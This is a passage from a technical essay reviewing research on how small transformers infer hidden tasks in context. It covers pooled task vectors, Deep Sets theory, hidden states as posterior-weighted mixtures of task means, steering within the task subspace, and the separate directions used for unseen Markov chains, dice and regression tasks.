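The current state is A, so the decoder uses the first row. Dividing that row by its total, 0.375, gives 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C, the same result as the induction head's. But the induction head only looks up what followed A, whereas $\varphi$ contains the frequencies for all three states and the decoder selects the row for the current one.

Two hidden layers are enough for this calculation. Let $f_{\tau\mu}$ be the frequency of the pair $\mu \to \tau$, and let $x_\mu$ be 1 if $\mu$ is the current state and 0 otherwise. A unit in the first hidden layer can compute

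$$\max(0,\; f_{\tau\mu} + x_\mu - 1)$$

which equals $f_{\tau\mu}$ for the current state and 0 for all others, because no frequency exceeds 1. The second hidden layer can approximate the logarithms of the selected row. The final step of the network exponentiates these scores and divides by their total, so the decoder doesn't have to do the division itself. A trained decoder may of course work differently.

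The two-point generalising predictor also adds 1 to every count, which matters in short sequences. With $N$ transitions and $C$ states, its formula in terms of frequencies is

$$\hat\pi(\tau \mid \mu) = \frac{f_{\tau\mu} + 1/N}{\sum_{\tau'} f_{\tau'\mu} + C/N}$$

In the example, this gives 1/6 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/3 for C. The decoder needs $1/N$ for this, and it can recover $1/N$ from the average when a sequence starts and ends in different states, because such a sequence enters its last state once more than it leaves it. In the table, the column for A adds up to 0.5 and the row for A to 0.375. The difference is 0.125, which is $1/N$.

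This fails only if the sequence ends in the state it started from, which happens about one time in ten with ten states. For example, the sequences ABA and ABABA have the same pair frequencies. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) gives the general rule that even with the best encoder, a mean can't distinguish two collections of items if each item makes up the same proportion of both. For long sequences, $1/N$ is so small that leaving it out hardly matters.

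For this to work with ten states, $\varphi$ needs at least 90 dimensions. The table has 100 entries, but they add up to 1, and in the long run a chain enters each state as often as it leaves it. That leaves 90 independent numbers, as many as a transition matrix has. Whatever the encoder does, $\varphi$ is a linear function of the pair frequencies, so with fewer dimensions some chains with different transition probabilities must share a long-run average.

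If $\varphi$ is a single number, two different two-state chains can have the same value. Suppose $\varphi$ is the average of +1 for every stay and −1 for every switch. This average is 0.8 for the sticky chain. It is also 0.8 for a chain that leaves A with probability 0.06 and B with probability 0.3, because both chains switch in 10% of their steps. After a B, the right probability of another B is 0.9 for the sticky chain and 0.7 for the other one, and no decoder can give both answers from the same input. A second number, such as the share of time spent in A, distinguishes the chains, since it is 1/2 for the sticky chain and 5/6 for the other.

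Memorising requires only a $\varphi$ that separates the particular chains in the training data, while generalising requires one that separates all possible chains.

The experiments support this argument. Gibson and colleagues found that, when $\varphi$ has about 100 dimensions or more, the minimal network's loss approaches that of the two-point generalising predictor on both training chains and new ones as the number of training chains grows. This is a second way for a network to predict new chains. A vector that supports it must contain the pair statistics, unlike the memorising transformer's task vector, from which a posterior over the training chains could be linearly decoded.

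A large $\varphi$ is not enough for the network to generalise. With few training chains, the network memorised them and predicted new chains poorly, even when $\varphi$ was large enough to hold all the pair frequencies. Memorising gives the lower training loss here too, so training did not favour generalising.

### Forcing the transformer to average

The minimal network receives neighbouring pairs as input and averages them exactly. A real transformer has to construct the pairs itself and pass everything through a shared residual stream, which might make generalising from an average much harder. Gibson and colleagues therefore returned to the full transformer and fixed the attention weights in its second attention layer to be equal. This rules out an induction head, but the rest of the network can still learn.

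They trained this transformer at several widths and with up to 4,096 chains. When the residual stream was wider than about 100 dimensions, the network again went through all four kinds of behaviour, including two-point generalising. The transformer can therefore learn to construct the pairs, average them and predict new chains from the average.

The control also helps explain why this solution didn't appear in the main experiments, where the transformer's width of 64 was too small for $\varphi$ to hold the 90 independent numbers. We don't yet know whether a wider transformer would learn this solution if it could also form an induction head. The published results for the control compare the network's predictions with the four reference predictors but don't include a test of what $\varphi$ contains.

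### What the theory of set functions guarantees

The design of the minimal network has a general justification in *Deep Sets*. Its main theorem concerns functions of a set that don't depend on the order of the items. If the items come from a countable collection, every such function $f$ has the form

$$f(X) = \psi\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \lambda(x)\Big)$$

for some encoder $\lambda$ and decoder $\psi$. The two-point predictors fit this description if the items are transitions. Apart from the memorising predictor's slight dependence on the first state, they use only the number of times each transition occurs and the current state, which the decoder receives separately. Transitions can occur repeatedly, and *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* extends the theorem to collections with repeated items, as long as their size is bounded.

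The theorem puts no lower limit on the size of the pooled vector. If the pairs are numbered from 1 to 100, the encoder can turn pair $j$ into the single number $256^{-j}$. A sequence of 256 states has at most 255 transitions, so in base 256 the $j$-th digit of the sum after the point is the count of pair $j$. This one number holds all 100 counts, but it would need 800 binary digits, and the usual 32-bit floating-point format keeps only 24.

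Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, object that the decoder in the theorem's proof would have to respond to differences far too small to compute with. They therefore require the encoder and decoder to be continuous. For sets of $M$ real numbers, the pooled vector then needs $M$ dimensions to guarantee that the design can represent every continuous function of the set. With even one dimension fewer, the design's worst error on some functions is no smaller than that of a constant output.

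For the Markov chains, the required size doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, because 100 numbers can hold the counts for all 100 kinds of transition. With continuous data, it can grow. Young (2026), in *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes*, studies networks that receive example inputs with their outputs and predict the output for a new input. One type, the conditional neural process, encodes each example, averages the results and passes the average to a decoder along with the new input. The minimal network has the same form if we treat each transition as an example, with the earlier state as input and the later one as output, and treat the current state as the new input.

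Young proves a lower bound on the error of such a network when it has to imitate Gaussian process regression, a standard method for fitting smooth curves. If the network averages $n$ encoded examples into a $d$-dimensional vector, and the new inputs satisfy a symmetry condition, its mean squared error is at least $1 - d/n$ times the mean square of the correct predictions. For 256 examples and 64 dimensions, the error is at least 75% of that mean square.

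These theorems establish which encoders and decoders exist, but not whether training will find them. *Deep Sets* replaces both functions with neural networks and trains them, and Wagstaff and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed to succeed even when the pooled vector is large enough. In the minimal network with few chains and 100 dimensions, an encoder and decoder that generalise do exist, but training leads to a pair that memorises because that pair has a lower training loss. The theory also doesn't specify how to divide the work between the encoder and the decoder. In practice, the decoder seems to do much of it, and *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) describes the decoder as supplying most of a conditional neural process's capacity.

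Young also shows what a network gains if it can weight the examples differently for each new input, as attention does. It can then compute a weighted average of the form

$$\frac{\sum_i k(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i k(x, x_i)}$$

where $x$ is the new input, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the examples, and $k$ measures how similar two inputs are. If $k$ is 1 for equal states and 0 for different ones, this is the share of each state among those that followed the current one, which is what an induction head computes. In Young's construction, the averaged vector needs only one dimension more than the output, so 11 for ten states. A plain average needs about 90, because it has to keep the frequencies for every state the decoder might ask about. This fits the remark of Gibson and colleagues that generalising from a task vector places much stronger demands on a network than an induction head does.

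The plain average has an advantage in memory. An induction head needs access to all earlier positions, whereas a network can update the average one transition at a time:

$$\varphi_n = \varphi_{n-1} + \frac{\lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n) - \varphi_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

The network only has to store the current average, the last state and the number of steps. Gibson and colleagues therefore suggest that the same design could work in systems without attention, such as recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence step by step, or even networks of chemical reactions.

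## Dice, regression and Markov chains in deeper transformers: hidden states as mixtures of task vectors

Gibson and colleagues could identify the task vector with one attention layer's output because their small networks average the sequence only in that layer. A transformer with more layers may pool evidence several times and combine the results, so Yan and colleagues use the task means $\theta_k$ of the residual stream as their task vectors, rather than the output of any particular component.

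This definition doesn't require tracing a circuit first. But a task mean is the same for every sequence, so it can't record what the network has inferred from a particular one. That information has to be in the hidden state $h_t$, the residual stream at position $t$, so the next step is to find where $h_t$ lies relative to the task means. The hidden state also contains more than $\varphi$ does, including the current token and, in late layers, parts of the coming prediction.

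### Three kinds of data

Yan and colleagues trained separate transformers on three kinds of sequence.

| | Hidden task | Sequence | Best prediction once the task is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Six face probabilities | 128 independent rolls | The same six probabilities every time |
| Regression | Six weights $w$ | 64 inputs $x$, each followed by $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise | $w \cdot x$ |
| Markov chains | Transition probabilities between six states | 192 states | The current state's transition probabilities |

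The dice and the chains come from the same kind of Dirichlet distribution that Gibson and colleagues used, and the regression weights come from a Gaussian. The dice and Markov networks have six layers, and the regression network has 16. All have a residual stream of 128 dimensions. Each training run took between 10 and 50 minutes on one graphics card.

For the tests in this section, each network learned three equally likely tasks. Networks trained on many more tasks also develop a second subspace for new tasks. In all three settings (dice, regression and Markov chains), someone who knows the task needs at most the current token to make the best prediction, so the rest of the sequence matters only as evidence about the task.

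### Four properties of the hidden state

Let $z$ be the task, $s_t$ the current token and $\mu_t$ the mean hidden state at position $t$ over all tasks. Yan and colleagues propose four properties that hidden states should have if a network recognises its training tasks.

Stability means that, late in a long sequence, the task and the current token determine the hidden state. If $m_{t,k,a}$ is the mean hidden state at position $t$ for task $k$ and current token $a$, then

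$$h_t = m_{t,z,s_t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon_t\|^2 \to 0$$

Two long sequences from the same chain that end in the same state then produce almost the same hidden state, however they began.

Additivity means that the task and the token make separate contributions:

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \theta_z + \nu_{s_t}$$

Here $\nu_a$ is a vector for token $a$, and it is the same whichever task is running.

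Mixing concerns shorter sequences, which leave some doubt about the task. The hidden state should then be a weighted average of the task means, again with the token's contribution added:

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k} \beta_{t,k}\, \theta_k + \nu_{s_t}, \qquad \beta_{t,k} \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \beta_{t,k} = 1$$

The posterior match specifies the weights:

$$\beta_{t,k} \approx P(z = k \mid s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

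A posterior match implies mixing. Once the posterior has settled on one task, it also implies additivity, and additivity implies stability.

### A mixture of three dice

Suppose three dice show a six with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and that each die's other five faces are equally likely. Suppose also that the task means at some layer are

$$\theta_1 = (0, 2), \qquad \theta_2 = (-2, -1), \qquad \theta_3 = (2, -1)$$

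These invented vectors sum to zero, as task means always do, and form the corners of a triangle. If the posterior match holds, the rolls move the hidden state around inside the triangle.

| Rolls so far | Posterior for the three dice | Mixture of task means | Probability that the next roll is a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0, 0) | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.625 | (0.75, −0.625) | 0.375 |
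| 6, 6 | 0.03, 0.13, 0.83 | (1.4, −0.9) | 0.45 |
| 6, 6, 2 | 0.05, 0.19, 0.75 | (1.12, −0.84) | 0.42 |

The first six favours the third die by 5 to 1 over the first and by 2.5 to 1 over the second, so the mixture moves towards the third corner. The 2 moves it back a little. The full hidden state after two sixes is $\mu_2 + (1.4, -0.9) + \nu_6$. Each point in the triangle corresponds to exactly one set of weights, so a researcher can subtract the mean and the token's contribution from the hidden state and recover the posterior from the point that remains.

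A plain average over the sequence gives mixture weights that differ from the posterior probabilities. The task mean of the stay-or-switch average is 0.8 for the sticky chain and −0.8 for the flipping chain. The sequence AAABB has an average of 0.5. Writing 0.5 as a mixture of the two task means gives the sticky chain a weight of 0.81, but its posterior probability is 0.988. After 60 stays and 40 switches, the average is 0.2 and the sticky chain's weight is only 0.63, although the odds in its favour are $9^{20}$ to 1.

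A transformer that pools by averaging can therefore match the posterior only after some later, nonlinear step. Attention may do part of the Bayesian updating itself. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied transformers trained on hidden Markov models and found that attention heads carry out a partial, parallel form of this updating. They predicted its details by modifying the equations for optimal prediction to account for attention's constraints.

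### From the mixture to a prediction

Yan and colleagues also prove that two more transformer blocks can turn a hidden state with the right mixture weights into a close approximation of the memorising predictor's output.

The first block has one hidden unit for each combination of a task $k$ and a token $a$. With $x_a$ equal to 1 for the current token and 0 otherwise, it selects the current token by the same construction as in the minimal network's decoder:

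$$\max(0,\; \beta_{t,k} + x_a - 1)$$

Only the units for the current token are active, and each adds the stored predictions for its task and token, multiplied by $\beta_{t,k}$. Three chains with six states each require 18 units, and each MLP in the trained networks has 512. The second block approximates the logarithms of the resulting probabilities, and the final normalisation turns these logarithms back into probabilities.

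The proof leaves out layer normalisation. It also assumes that the task and token vectors point in independent directions and that every transition probability exceeds some positive minimum. The proof shows that the geometry is enough for good predictions, but not that the trained networks use these particular blocks.

### Splitting the variance

To test stability and additivity, Yan and colleagues used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which divides the variation in a measurement among the factors that may account for it. They sorted the hidden states at the last position into cells, one for each combination of task and current token. Three chains with six states give 18 cells. The total variation then splits into four parts:

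$$SS_{\text{total}} = SS_{\text{within}} + SS_{\text{task}} + SS_{\text{token}} + SS_{\text{interaction}}$$

Each $SS$ is an average of squared distances. The first part measures how much hidden states vary within a cell, and would be zero if the task and token fully determined them. The other three describe differences between the cells' means. The task part measures how much the task averages differ, and the token part does the same for token averages. The interaction part measures how far the cells' means are from additive, that is, from the overall mean plus a task effect and a token effect.

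The table gives the within-cell part as a share of the total, and the interaction as a share of the differences between cells. Layers are numbered from 0 to 5.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, within cells | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Markov, within cells | 0.037 | 0.071 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Dice, interaction | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
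| Markov, interaction | <0.001 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.125 | 0.420 | 0.512 |

Regression inputs are continuous, so they can't be sorted into cells. The researchers instead fitted each hidden state as a linear function of the input, with either one slope for all tasks or a separate slope for each. Between layers 4 and 14, the task and input explained 92% to 96% of the variance. The share of variance that required separate slopes rose from under 0.1% to 11.7%.

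The small within-cell shares support stability, but they are weak evidence that a layer contains information about the task, because a layer that recorded only the current token would have a within-cell share of zero. To test for task information, Yan and colleagues used regression to predict the Markov network's hidden state from the task, the current state and the network's output scores. For each predictor they calculated a partial $R^2$, the share of the variance unexplained by the other two that it explains.

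| | Layers 0–1 | Layers 2–3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.03–0.05 | about 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Output scores | 0.04–0.05 | 0.36 at layer 2 | 0.86 |

The current state has a large partial $R^2$ throughout, about 0.9 up to layer 3 and 0.73 at layer 5. The hidden state in the first two layers therefore consists mostly of information about the current state, so its stability there is unsurprising. The clearest separate representation of the task is in the middle of the network, where the researchers extract their task vectors.

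### Why additivity fails in the last layers

In the last layer of the Markov network, interaction accounts for 51% of the differences between cells. The sticky and flipping chains show why this should happen. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state holds the probability that the next state is B:

| | Current state A | Current state B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky chain | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
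| Flipping chain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two chains have the same average, and so do the two states, so the task effect and the token effect are both zero and all the variation is interaction. Therefore, any layer that contains the finished prediction for a Markov chain cannot be additive in task and token.

This also explains the differences between the three experiments. The next roll of a die doesn't depend on the last one, so predicting it needs no interaction between task and input, and the interaction share in the dice network ends at 0.004. In regression, the prediction $w \cdot x$ is an interaction between the task $w$ and the input $x$, and the share rises in late layers.

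Yan and colleagues found that including the output scores in their regression absorbs essentially all of the late interaction. They conclude that the late interaction is a sign of the network computing its prediction, rather than a genuine interaction between task and token. This distinction seems too sharp to me, since the prediction itself depends jointly on the task and the current state.

Either way, a task mean from the last layer is a poor description of what the network represents about the task.

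### How well the mixtures fit

To test whether hidden states are mixtures of task vectors, the researchers looked for the weights that bring the mixture closest to each hidden state. They first fitted the weights by ordinary least squares, requiring them to add up to one, then replaced them with the nearest set of non-negative weights. The fit had an $R^2$ close to 1 in most layers and at most positions. It was lower early in the sequence and in the late layers of the regression and Markov networks, levelling off at 0.60 and 0.52 in the last two Markov layers.

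These values need a baseline, because the fitted formula also includes the overall mean and the token vectors. For layer 3 of the Markov network, Yan and colleagues got one by replacing the task means with random vectors of the same length. They also tried reference vectors found without task labels, by conditioning on the current state and then sorting the hidden states into three clusters.

| Reference vectors | Mixture fit ($R^2$) | Distance from posterior | Same most likely task |
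|---|---|---|---|
| Task means | 0.90 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Clusters found without labels | 0.90 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Random vectors | 0.58 | 0.61 | 72% |

Random vectors already reach 0.58, so the task means, at 0.90, improve the fit by only 0.32. Each cluster contained sequences from a single chain, so the triangle is present in the hidden states and doesn't depend on the researchers' labels.

### How closely the weights follow the posterior

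The distance in the table is the Hellinger distance,

$$H(\beta, \alpha) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\sqrt{\beta_k} - \sqrt{\alpha_k}\right)^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the true posterior. It ranges from 0 for identical weights to 1 for weights with no overlap. The weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.92, 0.04, 0.04) are about 0.10 apart, so an average distance of 0.11 means close but imperfect agreement. A linear regression of the true posterior on the mixture weights gave an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.16 for random vectors.

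Yan and colleagues found the same pattern for dice and regression. The match didn't depend on removing negative weights, and it became tighter in later layers. The weights can follow the posterior accurately even in the last Markov layers, where the mixture fits poorly, because they depend only on the part of the hidden state that lies in the plane of the triangle. Half of the variance can lie outside that plane without affecting them.

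Evidence accumulates about as fast as it does for the ten-state chains. After ten transitions, the true six-state chain is typically favored over a given alternative by a factor of roughly 4,000. The posterior is therefore nearly settled for most of the 192 positions, where a hidden state can match it just by being near the correct corner. The first dozen positions are a harder test of mixing, and the fit is weakest there.

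Other small transformers show similar matches. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) used a single hidden Markov process, in which the hidden variable changes along the sequence, whereas the tasks here stay fixed. A linear map from the final residual stream recovered the posterior over the process's hidden states, including its fractal pattern. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tested transformers with 2 to 3 million parameters on problems with exact posteriors. Attention patterns stabilised early, while the value vectors' encoding of the posterior kept getting more precise.

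A good linear match may not be a result of training. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studied transformers that receive the output of interacting agents with hidden states. Linear maps recovered the correct beliefs about two agents with an $R^2$ of at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 after 50,000 steps. The high initial $R^2$ is plausible because even random weights can combine earlier tokens into features that are correlated with the posterior. Yan and colleagues' comparison with random vectors shows that the choice of directions matters in a trained network, but it doesn't show how good the match would be in an untrained one.

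### Steering the network within the triangle

The strongest evidence comes from changing the hidden state. Yan and colleagues drew a random set of weights $\alpha^*$ and moved the hidden state to the corresponding point in the triangle:

$$h_t' = \mu_t + \sum_k \alpha^*_k\, \theta_k + (I - P)(h_t - \mu_t)$$

Here $P$ projects a vector onto the task subspace, which for three tasks is the plane of the triangle. The intervention replaces the hidden state's component in that plane and leaves the rest unchanged. If later layers use the position in the triangle as a posterior, the output should match a mixture of the three tasks' predictions with weights $\alpha^*$.

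The average KL divergence from this target fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In regression, the root-mean-square error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

To test whether the network merely selects the most likely task, the researchers computed the ideal predictions for that task alone. These predictions matched the target near the corners of the triangle but were much worse towards the middle, while the steered network's error stayed low throughout. Steering the Markov network all the way to the most likely task's corner gave a divergence of 0.092, compared with 0.062 for the full mixture.

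Another objection is that any movement of the hidden state within the correct plane might help. To test this, the researchers kept the plane but changed where the corners lay or which chain was assigned to each corner.

| Corners used to steer the Markov network | KL divergence from target |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.233 |
| Correct corners | 0.062 |
| Rotated by 30° | 0.075 |
| Rotated by 60° | 0.112 |
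| Two corners swapped | 0.143 |
| All three corners reassigned | 0.198 |

The error grows steadily as the corners move away from their correct positions. Even completely wrong corners give a slightly lower error than no steering, probably because an unsteered network late in a sequence puts almost all its weight on one chain, while most of the random targets divide the weight among several. Random vectors outside the plane barely help, with a divergence of 0.223.

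In the patching experiment on $\varphi$, Gibson and colleagues replaced the whole pooled vector, so they couldn't tell which part of its content the decoder used. Yan and colleagues steered the model by changing only two of 128 dimensions, and the output followed the weights they chose. This supports the view that later layers use these two dimensions as a graded estimate of the task, but it doesn't show whether the earlier layers form that estimate by averaging over the sequence.

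Steering also leaves about a quarter of the original divergence in the Markov network. One likely reason is that the task subspace doesn't contain everything the network represents about the task. At layer 3, where the researchers intervened, interaction already makes up 12.5% of the differences between cells. Any part of that interaction outside the plane still reflects the original chain after steering.

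### Chains with a longer memory

So far, the task and the current token have been enough to make the prediction. In a chain of order $w$, the next state depends on the last $w$ states. Yan and colleagues repeated their analysis with such chains, in networks also trained on 64 rarer chains.

With eight states and order 3, the task and the current state left 79% of the variance at layer 3 unexplained, while the task and the last three states left only 6%. With two states and order 10, the corresponding figures were 90% and 8%. Stability therefore holds when one conditions on as many states as the chain uses. Additivity was less reliable, since the two-state chains of orders 3 and 5 still had an interaction share of about 0.20.

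The mixture weights stayed close to the posterior at orders 1 to 3, with Hellinger distances of 0.12 to 0.13. At order 3 the best match was one layer deeper, which the researchers attribute to the extra computation that longer stretches require.

### Bracket strings hidden among random tokens

Yan and colleagues also constructed a case in which no fixed number of recent tokens is enough. Each task is a specific string of 20 balanced brackets. To make a sequence, they start with 192 random tokens, select each position with probability 0.25, and overwrite the first 20 selected positions with the string's brackets, in order. The network has to find the brackets among the random tokens and work out which string they belong to.

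Two shorter strings show why a brief summary fails:

| Complete string | First six brackets | Seventh bracket |
|---|---|---|
| `(()()())()` | `(()()(` | `)` |
| `()(()(()))` | `()(()(` | `(` |

After six brackets, both strings still have two open brackets and end with the same three brackets. They differ only in the second and third brackets, but the next bracket depends on that difference. With a longer list of strings, any earlier bracket may be the one that distinguishes two candidates.

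The trained network's hidden states reflect this. The researchers measured the share of the variance in these states that the task and the last three planted brackets did not explain. It was nearly 1 at positions where a bracket has to match a distant one, and nearly zero elsewhere.

They then compared two possible summaries, the number of open brackets and the complete list of brackets so far. The count left 58% to 84% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, while the list left only 2% to 4%. After seven brackets, a probe could also identify the exact list with 98.6% accuracy, although there are 35 possible lists and only four possible counts.

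The figure near 1 is hard to reconcile with these later results if "the task" means the complete string. The string and the current position determine all the brackets so far, which explain about 97% of the variance. The figure makes more sense as a measure of what the last three brackets alone leave unexplained.

A task mean describes a bracket-string task poorly. The hidden state can settle for a die, because its probabilities stay the same throughout the sequence, but a bracket string requires a different prediction at each stage, and only random tokens remain after its twentieth bracket. The long-run average that defines $\theta_k$ therefore describes a stage at which the task no longer affects what the network has to predict.

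Yan and colleagues attribute the failure to the unlimited memory of bracket languages, in which a bracket can depend on another one arbitrarily far back. That can't be the whole explanation, because in ordinary strings with one type of bracket, the number of open brackets is enough to determine which brackets may come next. Transformers trained on such strings appear to represent this number. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) recovered it with probes at high accuracy, while accuracy on a control task stayed near the random baseline.

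A follow-up, *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026), reports the selectivity of such probes, which measures how much better they predict the real number than control labels. Selectivity was 49% for one type of bracket and 86% for one of six interleaved types. The earlier study suggests that the number is easier to recover with more types because each type's count changes less often.

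The fixed list of tasks is therefore what rules out a short summary in the planted strings. The network has to identify one string among many, and each bracket it has received is evidence about which one.

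## What the deeper transformers do with tasks they were not trained on

When a network is trained on only three tasks, a position in the triangle of task means covers every possibility it has to consider. A new die or a new Markov chain is not one of those possibilities. To study how a network handles new tasks, Yan and colleagues trained transformers of the same kind on a mixture of three common tasks and up to 1,024 rare ones. As the number of rare tasks grew, the networks began to predict from statistics of the sequence, and these predictions came to depend on directions outside the task subspace.

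### Three major tasks and a pool of minor ones

Each of three major tasks supplies 30% of the training sequences, and a pool of equally likely minor tasks supplies the other 10%. The researchers draw all tasks once, before training, and train a separate network for each pool size. A network trained on Markov chains gets 3.84 million sequences, about 1.15 million of them from each major chain. A single minor chain supplies 384,000 sequences, but each chain in a pool of 1,024 supplies only 375.

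The test tasks are new draws from the same distribution as the training tasks. Yan and colleagues call them "out-of-distribution" because they are not on the training list. Tasks from a different distribution can be much harder. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses linear attention, a simplified form without the exponentials, on tasks from low-dimensional subspaces. The trained model handles any new task in the span of its training subspaces but fails outside that span. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues found that transformers trained on linear functions can generalise to the whole space of tasks, but only if the training tasks are diverse enough by a measure other than their number.

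Yan and colleagues compared each network with a memorising predictor and a generalising one, which is the counting rule for dice and Markov chains and ridge regression for the regression tasks. They then took the logarithm of a ratio of KL divergences:

$$\rho = \log \frac{D_{\text{mem}}}{D_{\text{gen}}}$$

A negative $\rho$ means that the network is closer to the memorising predictor than to the generalising one. For Markov chains, $\rho$ was −4.15 with 4 minor tasks, −1.45 with 64, and +2.99 with 1,024, where the network was about 20 times closer to the generalising predictor. The sign changed at around 150 minor tasks. The pattern was the same for dice and regression, and the networks that moved towards the generalising predictor also predicted new tasks well.

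A network can use both ways of predicting. Imagine an observer who knows the three major tasks and assumes that every other sequence comes from a fresh draw. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sequence $s$ does not come from a major task is

$$w = \frac{0.1\, g(s)}{0.1\, g(s) + 0.3 \sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k(s)}$$

where $g(s)$ is the probability that the generalising predictor gives the whole sequence. Take the three dice from the earlier example, which show a one with probabilities 0.18, 0.16 and 0.1. After five ones in a row, $w$ has risen from 0.1 to 0.81, and the observer predicts mostly by counting. A sequence typical of a major die would instead push $w$ towards zero. The comparison with two separate predictors doesn't establish whether the networks weigh them in this way.

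### Why a few task means cannot represent every new task

Three task means span a plane, where two coordinates specify each point, but a new die has five free probabilities. A smooth code can't represent five independent numbers with two, just as the minimal network couldn't represent every two-state chain with a single pooled number.

Yan and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Fix the current token, and let $\mu(z)$ be the hidden state that the network settles on in long sequences from task $z$. Let $k$ be the dimension of the task subspace, and let $d$ be the number of independent directions in which the correct prediction can change when the task changes slightly. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

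- The hidden state settles, so that $\mu(z)$ exists for the tasks in some small region.
- The network's predictions for these tasks are within $\delta$ of the correct ones.
- A change in the hidden state changes the prediction by at most $L$ times as much.
- The hidden states for these tasks are at most $C$ apart.

Some task in the region then has a hidden state whose distance from the task subspace, shifted to account for the current token, is at least

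$$\frac{c - \delta}{L} - \frac{C}{2^{d/k} - 1}$$

where $c$ depends on how strongly the correct prediction varies with the task. The theorem covers dice and Markov chains but not regression, because it requires a finite set of outputs.

The proof uses tasks in the region that are at least some small distance apart. As that distance shrinks, the number of such tasks that fit grows as the inverse of the distance to the power $d$. Their predictions differ, so by the third assumption their hidden states must also be separated. But the number of well-separated points that fit into a bounded part of the task subspace grows only as the inverse distance to the power $k$, so if $d$ is larger than $k$, some hidden states must lie outside it. Without a limit on $L$, the network could encode the extra numbers in tiny differences between hidden states, as in the construction that stores 100 counts in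 the digits of one number.

This bound is too weak to be useful for the dice and Markov networks. Here $d = 5$ and $k = 2$, so the second term is $C/4.7$. The first term can't exceed $C/8$, because the third assumption also forces $C$ to be large when the predictions vary a lot, so the bound is negative. A more general inequality in the proof gives a positive distance, but at most about 6% of $C$. The theorem supports the idea that new tasks need extra directions, especially when $d$ is much larger than $k$. It does not imply that those directions are orthogonal to the task subspace, since a hidden state can leave the subspace at a shallow angle.

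### Overlap with the task subspace

Yan and colleagues measured the angle by projecting average hidden states from new tasks onto the task subspace of the three major tasks. The projection continued to explain a large share of the variation during training when there were few minor tasks, but with many, this share started high and fell close to zero.

A low overlap means little by itself, because two random planes in 128 dimensions are almost perpendicular. If overlap is the average squared cosine of the angles between two planes (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular), random planes have an average overlap of 2/128, or about 0.016. The researchers therefore searched without restriction for the two directions that matter most for predicting new Markov chains, meaning those whose removal raised the loss most.

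| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the task subspace | 0.145 | 0.079 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.025 |

For 95% of random planes, the overlap is between about 0.002 and 0.043. Only the first two layers have overlaps above that range. At the middle layer the researchers followed through training, the overlap was 0.08 to 0.14 during the first 3,000 steps and later fell to between 0.014 and 0.026.

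Training therefore separated directions that had overlapped, leaving them about as unrelated as two random planes, which is what "near-orthogonal" means here. Yan and colleagues tentatively attribute the separation to interference. Later layers use the position in the task subspace as a posterior over the major tasks, so storing a new task's statistics there would create false evidence for one of them.

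The task subspace still contains some information about new chains. Their transition statistics predict the position of their hidden states within it with an $R^2$ of 0.49, compared with 0.05 for random directions outside it. This position seems to reflect which major chains a new chain resembles. Testing whether the network needs this information to predict the new chain requires an intervention.

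### Removing one subspace at a time

The researchers ran two complementary interventions on networks with many minor tasks. The first subtracts a multiple of the hidden state's component in the task subspace:

$$h' = h - \gamma P h$$

Here $P$ projects onto the subspace, and $\gamma$ is 1.5 for dice, 2 for regression and 2.5 for Markov chains. The second does the same to a new-task subspace.

To find that new-task subspace, the researchers first excluded the task subspace and most of the directions that encode the current token, since suppressing those would harm every prediction. Among the remaining directions, they used gradient ascent to find the ones whose suppression most increased the loss on minor tasks. They kept six directions for dice and Markov chains and two for regression. They used no sequences from major tasks in the search, and they evaluated the result on separate data that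 included new tasks.

The table gives the increase in loss as a percentage of the in-context gain, which is the amount by which the context normally lowers the loss. At 100%, the intervention cancels the whole benefit of the context.

| | Task subspace removed: major tasks | Task subspace removed: new tasks | New-task subspace removed: major tasks | New-task subspace removed: new tasks | Random directions removed |
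|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, layers 1–4 | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% | 3% |
| Markov chains, layers 2–4 | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% | 3% |
| Regression, layers 9–12 | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% | 2% |

The contrast is large in all three settings. In a repeat with three new random seeds and the layers fixed in advance, the first intervention again cancelled more than the full gain on major tasks (177% for dice and 130% for Markov chains). The exact percentages are less certain. For regression, the loss on new tasks is 130% to 175% in the layer-by-layer results, but the table gives an average of 85% for the same layers.

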